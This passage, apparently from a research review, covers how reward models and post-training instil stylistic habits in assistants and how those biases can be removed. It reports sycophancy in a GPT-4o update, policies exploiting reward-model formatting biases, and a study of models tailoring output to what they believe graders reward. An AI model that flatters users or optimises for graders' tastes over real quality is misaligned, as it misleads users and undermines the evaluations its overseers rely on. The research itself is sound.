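so the odds of a list rise by the same factor, e^(b/β), as in the example of overused words. With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 148. A 20% share means odds of 0.25, which rise to 37, or a share of about 97%. At that point, the extra lists have added 0.39 points to the average reward and cost only 0.15 points in penalty. With β = 1, the share would rise only to 29%.

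This result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that answers with lists are neither better nor worse in other ways. Differences in quality that are unrelated to lists cancel out of the odds, however large they are, so the bonus doesn't have to outweigh them. A reward model can therefore look only mildly biased in best-of-n sampling and still push a policy strongly towards lists.

### Training against biased reward models

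Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with four reward models. One was a baseline, and they say they removed samples containing the formatting under study from its training data. The other three were also trained on extra pairs that favoured bold text, lists or both. In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B-it generated five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. Each reward model ranked the answers, and the researchers then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3-8B-it on the answers it ranked best and worst for each prompt.

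All four trained policies used more bold text and more lists than the original model. The reward model with extra bold pairs led to more bold text than the baseline did, and the one with both kinds of pair increased both bold text and lists. The original model and the prompts were the same each time, so the differences between the trained policies came from the reward models. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model's formatting preferences can carry over to a policy.

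The increase under the baseline is harder to explain for lists, because that reward model had chosen the list version in only 51% of test pairs. But each pair compared the same answer with and without a list. If a policy's better answers also tend to contain lists, a reward model that passes this test by ignoring lists will still rank those answers first, and DPO will make lists more common.

The second experiment compared three training methods, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained only on example answers and almost never used bold text. It used the reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. Offline DPO collected the starting model's answers to 60,000 prompts and trained on them all at once. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and the latest version of the model generated new answers for each round. PPO scored new answers throughout training.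 The table also gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is judged by GPT-4, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% | 80.5% |

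Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger increases under iterative DPO and PPO to the new answers, which let the policy keep finding and exploiting the reward model's biases. The figures for bold text suggest how. If a policy uses bold text in 0.37% of its answers, and those answers are spread evenly across prompts, fewer than 2% of prompts will have a bold answer among five samples. Nearly all the pairs for offline DPO therefore contained no direct evidence about bold text. Once a policy uses bold text in 4.2% of its answers, about 19% of prompts have at least one bold answer, so the next round has far more evidence about it. Consistent with this, the first round of iterative DPO produced about as much formatting with 20,000 prompts as offline DPO did with 60,000.

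The penalty on drift may also have contributed. At the start of each round of iterative DPO, the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty no longer held the policy close to its starting point. If the bonus multiplies the odds of a list by 1.65 in each round, one round raises the share of answers with lists from 20% to 29%, and three rounds raise it to 53%. PPO also began with a weaker penalty than DPO. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using new answers.

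Under iterative DPO, the odds of bold text rose 99-fold and the odds of a list rose 3.4-fold, even though this reward model had preferred the two features about equally often in test pairs. The reward model may still have favored bold text by a larger margin, or bold text may have increased more because almost any answer can contain a bold phrase, while many can't sensibly become a list.

The other two columns don't show a simple trade of substance for style. Mathematics accuracy rose by 3.6 points under iterative DPO and fell by 3.3 under PPO. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 probably include some real improvement, but the GPT-4 judge also favours bold text and lists, and adjusting for length doesn't remove that preference.

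The table has no online run with the baseline reward model, but Zhang and colleagues also tested two models other teams had trained from the same starting point, with larger preference datasets and no deliberately added bias. The iterative DPO model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, while the PPO model used bold text in 7.85% and lists in 57.4%. Ordinary reward models can evidently increase formatting about as much as deliberately biased ones.

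In newer systems too, the training method can determine whether a habit becomes stronger or weaker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with rewards from rubrics. One method raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58. The other, which used pairwise rewards and a curriculum of training tasks, lowered it to 7.52. The model that became more repetitive also put stray symbols into its stories, including one where the name of a newspaper should have been. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pairwise rewards from that of the curriculum.

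### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case in a commercial assistant concerns a few odd words, including "goblin" and "gremlin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

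With GPT-5.4, the creatures became more common still, and a second investigation found many of them in conversations where the user had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common with the setting as without it.

This alone doesn't show that a reward was involved. The setting worked through a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and the prompt called for "playful use of language". A model could mention goblins because it was following those instructions, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the pattern.

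To look for another cause, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were. The answers could also differ in other ways, so those that mentioned goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout. Training would have made the word more common in either case.

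OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions rose during training in answers with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. For example, if mentions went from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt, they might go from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. The same network produces both kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit rewarded in one setting will stay there.

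The habit could then pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse some of a model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

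OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

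The evidence that a reward signal encouraged the habit is strong, because the audit, the growth during training and the spread to other prompts all support it. But the account is OpenAI's own, and it includes neither the underlying data nor a comparison of training runs with and without the reward. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality, but retiring it removed a system prompt from a finished model, so the fall is weak evidence of the reward's effect. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the signal came from a scalar reward model or from a language model with grading instructions.

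### Flattery in GPT-4o and the Arena version of Llama 4

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

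A change in weights can be enough to reverse a preference. Suppose that the main signal subtracts 0.3 points for flattery and the users' ratings add 0.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery loses 0.14 points:

0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14

With equal weights, it gains 0.1 points. Now suppose that 10% of the policy's answers flatter the user before training. With β = 0.1, the formula for the odds takes that share to about 3% with the first set of weights and 23% with the second, although neither signal has changed. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.)

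This case is weaker evidence about rewards than the goblin case because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". It calls its assessment early and reports no test of the thumbs-up signal on its own.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. They relied on users' approval, which isn't a reliable way to detect whether a model has learned to please users. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

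Public leaderboards can have a similar effect. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one released for download reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta had described it as an experimental version optimized for conversation, and its answers were conspicuously long and chatty, with many emojis. It's unclear from Meta's description whether this style came from a reward model, example answers or a system prompt.

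The case shows why a developer might want such a style. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models can rise on Chatbot Arena by exploiting voters' formatting preferences. A developer who tests several versions of a model there and promotes the highest-ranked one is, in effect, applying best-of-n sampling to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model. The voters' preference for long or lively answers could then shape the assistant even if no reward model favored such answers.

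### What tuning does to a model's prose

Most commercial developers don't publish their reward models or let outsiders repeat the training, so researchers study the assistants' writing instead. For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, blogs, academic writing and transcripts of speech. They gave six models about 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. Two of the models were base versions of Llama 3, which had learned only to predict text. The other four were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

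The researchers counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "she crossed the room, smiling at the guests", 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often and joined phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often, but used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often. The tuned Llama models also used participial clauses and nominalizations much more often than the human writers, while the base versions stayed much closer to the human rates. Larger models generally showed the same patterns as smaller ones.

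Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The tuned Llama models also favoured some of these words, but less strongly. The base models also had a few extreme ratios, but at least one was an accident. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

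The contrast between Llama 3's base and instruction-tuned models is good evidence that something after pretraining created the style. It doesn't show that the reward model was responsible, because instruction tuning can include training on example answers as well as on preferences. Reinhart and colleagues say they can't determine the cause more precisely because the developers haven't publicly documented the process. Juzek and Ward had the same difficulty in their study of "delve" and other overused words.

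For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier to identify which assistant wrote each one. It was right 97.1% of the time on new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer and removing its punctuation and formatting lowered the accuracy only to 88.9%, so word choice alone identified most answers. Words and phrases typical of GPT-4o included "certainly" and "such as", while those typical of Claude included "according to" and "based on".

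The researchers then kept only the Markdown and replaced all other text with "xxx". The classifier still identified the five assistants 73.1% of the time. It identified four smaller instruction-tuned models 77.7% of the time and their base versions 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Distinctive formatting therefore seems to come mostly from later training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the tuned models answered conversational prompts while the base models continued passages of web text, a task that gives less reason to use headings or lists.

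Newer work suggests that tuned models still have recognisable styles:

- *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models from 2025 use a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than either older models or human news writers.
- In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six language models imitated individual human reviewers, but each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster.
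- *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when language models made only minimal edits to people's essays, the use of adjectives rose by 40% to 87% and the use of pronouns fell by 31% to 56%.

None of these comparisons varies the reward model. The 2025 models, for example, probably differ from older ones in size and training data as well as in how developers tuned them.

The direction of the effect can also differ between developers. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how often 12 models used em dashes, which many readers associate with AI writing. Each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, first with no style instructions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for six of the models.

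| Model | No style instruction | Told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate was within the human range. GPT-5.4's much lower rate shows that such a habit can largely disappear between generations of a developer's models.

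Freeburg argues that models learn to use dashes from Markdown in their pretraining data, and that RLHF then strengthens or suppresses this tendency. He tested this by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced four em dashes and 28 pieces of Markdown in 8,186 words, and the tuned model produced no em dashes and five pieces of Markdown in 9,241 words. Tuning appears to have reduced this model's formatting. The evidence on dashes is weak, because all four would fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time even if both versions used dashes at the same rate. Freeburg acknowledges that he uses "RLHF" as shorthand for everything developers do after pretraining, so his results can't identify the reward model as the cause.

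Researchers know least about the newest assistants. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of current releases. One exception is Anthropic's own sycophancy audit, which scores models from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 1.77, each over roughly 4,000 automated investigations. One user found the prose of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra denser than that of earlier models, while others praised Opus 5.5 for writing more clearly than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues point out that reports like these can't be used to determine which part of a model's training produced a habit.

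### Other sources of the same habits

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a style without any reward model, because it trains a model to reproduce the form of its example answers as well as their content. Many of those examples come from other language models. *SCAR* (2024) reports that answers from GPT-3.5 tended to follow one structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while answers from many different people varied more.

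To test how well style spreads through fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, one on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and the other on answers from Gemma 2 9B. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. This lowered the classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

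These results make it harder to trace a habit to its origin. If a reward model taught ChatGPT to use bold headings, another company's model could pick them up through fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, even if that company's own reward model penalised bold text. The original reward model would then have caused the habit indirectly. The goblins may have passed between generations of OpenAI's models in this way. But if people had written the original examples in that style, the same headings would not have come from a reward model at all.

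Fine-tuning for tone can also change other behavior. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, although their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. Training for warmth could therefore make an assistant flattering or overly agreeable even without any reward for agreement.

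Written instructions can change an assistant's style without any training. In Freeburg's test, an instruction to avoid Markdown completely removed headings, bullets and bold text from the output of 11 of the 12 models, and almost completely from that of the other. Instructions work less well on some habits. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words after Freeburg told it not to use any. OpenAI also first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, the night before it began to restore the older version. App users usually see the combined effect of a model's training and its system prompt, so the same model may write differently when researchers test it without that prompt.

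Reinforcement learning can also change wording that no reward acts on directly. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies training in which a program checks only the final answer to a problem. Because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning before that answer is worded, the wording can become strange or even unreadable. For example, a small Llama model trained on school mathematics began to use familiar terms with different meanings. Users may never see this reasoning, but it shows that a change of style during reinforcement learning doesn't always reflect a preference for that style.

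A model's style may also depend on what it has learned about its graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this with code, using several stages of an OpenAI o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each stage on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers measured how much more often the first copy used list comprehensions than the second.

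A positive gap means the code matched the graders' supposed taste more often than the other authority's. The gap tended to grow between the early and late stages of reinforcement learning. It stayed small when the invented documents gave conflicting preferences to two authorities other than graders. In a separate check, the gap was 86 percentage points for an open model that another organisation had trained to exploit its rewards, compared with 33 for the original model.

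The test used neutral choices of coding style in experimental models, and its result may not apply to the prose of a released assistant. If it does, a model could learn from articles about reward models that graders favour bullet points, and then use more of them even if it had never received a higher score for doing so.

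## Methods for removing stylistic preferences

OpenAI could stop rewarding mentions of goblins by dropping one reward signal, but this isn't possible when a single reward model scores everything and the unwanted preference is only part of what it has learned. Researchers have instead tried changing the training data or the training procedure, or correcting the finished model. These methods can usually weaken the preference they target, but they may also reduce accuracy, strengthen another preference or remove one that helped readers.

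### Deleting or reweighting training pairs

The simplest method is to delete every training pair in which an answer contains the unwanted feature. Zhang and colleagues tried this with bold text and lists. The resulting reward model chose bold text in 49.0% of test pairs and lists in 52.5%, compared with 89.0% and 92.5% for an uncorrected model. But the filter removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell in all four categories of the RewardBench benchmark, by 3.7 to 7.6 percentage points.

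Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller dataset. They don't report a model trained on a random 43% of the pairs, so the loss could also depend on which pairs they deleted. A reward model trained without any answers that contain lists may be worse at scoring such answers.

The uncorrected model behind the starting figures of 89.0% and 92.5% may have been trained with deliberately biased pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports the same figures for a reward model trained that way.

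*Patterning in Practice* describes a gentler method that keeps every pair but changes its weight, based on the pair's estimated effect on the reward model's benchmark losses. With a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, this raised accuracy by 14.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy, which is the average of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores, stayed about the same, so the Easy and Normal scores must have fallen by a combined total of about 14 points. Some loss on the Easy comparisons is reasonable, because a model that relied on style got some of them right for the wrong reason.

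The reweighting also lowered accuracy on some safety questions. The researchers traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an experiment on those pairs. The weights worked without recalculation for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but only partly for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual augmentation adds training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature. The preferred answer remained unchanged and was still labeled as preferred, so the new pair taught the reward model that adding jargon doesn't make a worse answer preferable. They fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also included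 some ordinary examples.

Average miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a model disagrees with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
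| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Nearly all the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Either rise could be due to chance, although the confidence intervals are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the results before and after training were separate samples, when both come from the same pairs.

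One would also expect these rises from the method. The original models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often. The response with the feature loses in every new pair, so nothing in the new pairs limits how strongly a reward model learns to penalise it.

More selective data might have avoided this. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o label the training pairs for lists, they also asked it whether the user wanted a list. For jargon, they asked whether the question was technical. The procedure they describe doesn't use these answers. They could have added lists only where the user hadn't asked for one, and included other pairs in which the response with a list was the better response.

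Correcting for length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as correcting for each one alone. The models chose jargon in just over 23% of pairs, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate of 20.9%. They chose the longer answer in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still above the human rate of 33.7%. Their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. But GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test rewrites from similar instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon.

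He et al. built the same kind of pair, but used a trained explainer to suggest which features to target. They used GPT-4o to add one of six suspected biases, such as padding or more decisive wording, to each rejected answer. They also fine-tuned control models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench tests reward models against answers that exploit their weaknesses, and one of its categories covers style. Each table cell gives accuracy for the original model, the control and the model fine-tuned on targeted data.

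| Reward model | All of RewardHackBench | Style category only |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8% | 74.6 / 79.8 / 78.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7% | 72.0 / 75.7 / 75.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0% | 80.3 / 79.8 / 79.8% |

The targeted data gave the best overall score for all three models, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. In the style category, targeted data never beat ordinary data. It helped more on JudgeBiasBench, a separate test of bias, where FsfairX scored 70.4% with targeted data and 65.1% with ordinary data. General accuracy, measured on JudgeBench, changed by less than two points in either direction.

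### When another preference grows

*OffsetBias* (2024) presents training data aimed at several known weaknesses of evaluators, including preferences for length, concrete detail and familiar knowledge. On its own benchmark of 160 comparisons, a judge built on Llama 3 8B scored 51.2% before training, 66.3% after training on ordinary data and 85.0% with the OffsetBias data.

Lists were not among the targets. In the neutrality test by Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX favoured lists more strongly after retraining on this data (84%, up from 68.5%) and bold text less strongly. Its mild preference for affirmative openings (59.5%) became a clear penalty (30.5%). Across all six features, the average distance from 50% fell only from 24 points to 21.

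Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so a reward model that can no longer rely on length may rely more on lists. Lists similarly gained weight in LMSYS's regression when it left out length. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argues that correcting one bias can redirect a policy's training towards other features correlated with it. The OffsetBias result is consistent with a similar shift inside the reward model, but the retraining changed too many things at once to establish the cause.

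### Giving style its own score

Another approach is to let the reward model learn the preference in a separate part, then discard that part. *ODIN* (2024) introduced this for length. Its reward model has two output layers, called heads, that take the same internal representation as input. Training encourages a correlation with length in the first head's scores and discourages it in the second's. Reinforcement learning uses only the second head. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and improved the resulting policy.

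Zhang and colleagues extended the method to formatting. One head produces a score A, meant to capture quality, and the other a score D, meant to capture formatting. The ranking loss for each pair uses their sum:

−log sigmoid([A(chosen) + D(chosen)] − [A(rejected) + D(rejected)])

In the kettle example, the plain answer scored 2.0 and the bold one 2.5. The heads can produce these totals by giving both answers an A of 2.0 and only the bold one a D of 0.5. They could also put the whole difference in A and leave D at zero. The ranking loss can't tell these apart, so the researchers add a correlation loss:

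|ρ(A, n)| − ρ(D, n)

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest when A is uncorrelated with n and D is perfectly correlated with it. The constant λ weights this loss relative to the ranking loss. If training succeeds, A alone gives the two kettle answers the same score.

The paper's statement that the evaluation used only D is almost certainly a mistake. By the paper's definitions, training pushes D to reward formatting, so a test of D should have found an extreme preference for bold text. The near-neutral results fit A instead, and *ODIN* also discards the head tied to the unwanted feature.

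The correlation is also hard to estimate for rare features. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of answers contain bold text, so a batch of 128 answers would have fewer than three on average. The correlation then depends on those few answers, and it is undefined if the batch has none. The researchers therefore grouped pairs by whether they contained the feature and skipped the correlation loss for batches without it. They call this step reordering. The last column of the table averages the four RewardBench categories.

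| Method | Bold version wins | List version wins | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Deleting pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two heads for bold text, no reordering | 56.0% | not reported | 76.1% |
| Two heads for bold text, with reordering | 54.5% | not reported | 85.6% |
| Two heads for lists, with reordering | not reported | 54.0% | 86.1% |
| Two heads for both, with reordering | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

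Without reordering, the correction for bold text lowered accuracy by about 8 points, more than deleting the pairs did. Reordering eliminated this loss on RewardBench, but the researchers had first removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list. The result is therefore evidence that the model kept its general ability, but it doesn't measure how the model now handles the comparisons that the correction affects most.

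### Removing a direction from the activations

Retraining isn't always practical, so several methods edit a finished reward model while it scores an answer. Just before the last layer produces a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to an unwanted feature. For length, they average the activations for padded correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p. They then correct each new activation h:

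corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far h extends along p. With α = 1, the formula removes exactly that much.

Suppose each activation h has only two numbers and the difference between the averages is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). A concise answer has the activation (2, 1) and a padded version has (2.6, 1.8). If the last layer subtracts the second number from the first, the concise answer scores 1.0 and the padded one 0.8. For the concise answer, p · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the correction subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the padded answer, p · h = 3, and subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both answers now score 1.4.

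The correction would work equally well whether the original model rewarded or penalised padding, which is useful because newer reward models often penalise it. On the mathematics problems, it narrowed the gap between the scores of padded and concise solutions in both kinds of model. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised padding in mathematics, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. This rise is in the intended direction if the aim is to stop correct answers from scoring poorly because of padding, but it moves the model further from neutrality on length.

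Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-64 sampling. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For the AlpacaEval test, they derived a new direction from other AlpacaEval prompts, so a direction derived from mathematics may not be good enough for general conversation.

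To find a direction for hedging, the researchers subtracted the average activation for "The answer is..." from the average for "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Removing this direction reduced the penalty on hedges in all five reward models. Each model then generally preferred the direct version when it could identify the correct answer and the hedged version when it couldn't. A fixed penalty on hedges had presumably masked this more sensible pattern.

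The effect of the correction depends on its strength. For confidence labels such as "confidence: high", full removal raised the correlation between the confidence level the model favoured and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B almost unchanged. At α = 1.5, which reverses the direction rather than just removing it, the correlation was close to zero in every model.

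Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that neither correction made the models meaningfully worse, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points. That threshold is lenient, since 5 points is roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The method failed for agreement with users. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time when it was right and 58.3% of the time when it was wrong. A good correction would lower only the second figure, but the researchers couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other losses. A direction for agreement is the same whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it lowers the score for agreeing in both cases. The reward should instead depend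 on both agreement and correctness.

### Editing neurons and learned features

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, edits individual neurons. They count five features in 500 RewardBench examples: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers and words repeated from the prompt. They find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each count. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces those neurons' activations with their median values, so the activations no longer vary with the answer's style. It edits 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

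The researchers compared CIRM with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character, and the other estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that variation. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

| Method | GRM (Easy / Normal / Hard) | FsfairX (Easy / Normal / Hard) |
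|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.7 / 71.5 / 45.7% | 88.4 / 75.7 / 49.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 84.0 / 71.6 / 51.3% | 82.4 / 77.1 / 59.6% |
| Estimated length effect | 69.5 / 70.2 / 67.0% | 59.6 / 74.1 / 80.1% |
| CIRM | 86.2 / 71.9 / 47.6% | 89.0 / 75.7 / 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the trade-off between Easy and Hard comparisons, but it does so mostly by changing very little. GRM's gap between the two fell from 41 points to 39, while FsfairX's rose from 39 to 40. Subtracting the estimated length effect almost closed GRM's gap and lowered its score on the Normal comparisons by 1.3 points, but it overcorrected FsfairX, which then favoured plainer answers.

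*SteerRM* reports larger gains from editing features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. The method compares versions of the same answer written in different styles, finds the features that respond strongly and consistently to style, and suppresses them. This raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models while preserving overall performance. Both SteerRM and CIRM find style mainly in the early layers, which suggests that reward models detect it before they process much of the meaning.

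CIRM and the targeted data from He and colleagues both target several biases at once. CIRM needs no retraining and a developer can switch it off, but it only handles features that a program can count. The rewritten pairs in He and colleagues' data can target decisive wording or padding, and they produced clearer gains for FsfairX than CIRM did, although on different benchmarks. However, they require fine-tuning, and most of that gain came from the additional training.

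### How a correction can go too far

Forcing a reward model to be neutral about style also removes its justified preferences. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for any list. A list should gain 1 point in instructions for descaling a kettle, but lose 1 point in an explanation of the causes of a war. The model's score is correct for the instructions and 2 points too high for the explanation. Removing the bonus makes both scores wrong by 1 point. The model would now pass a neutrality test, but its average error would still be 1 point.

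The two-head method can even create a penalty for bold text. Suppose that answers with bold text deserve 0.3 more points on average because their substance is better. To make the quality head's scores uncorrelated with bold text, training must subtract 0.3 points for the bold text itself. An answer with bold text would then score lower than the same answer without it. Zhang and colleagues' corrected models chose bold text about half the time, so they don't show this penalty, but the risk grows with the real difference in quality.

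Rewritten pairs carry a similar risk for tone. One bias that He and colleagues trained against is adding precise statements of uncertainty. Penalising them makes sense when the numbers are invented, as in their example. But if every such statement appears in a rejected answer, the reward model may also learn to penalise a forecast that gives a justified range.

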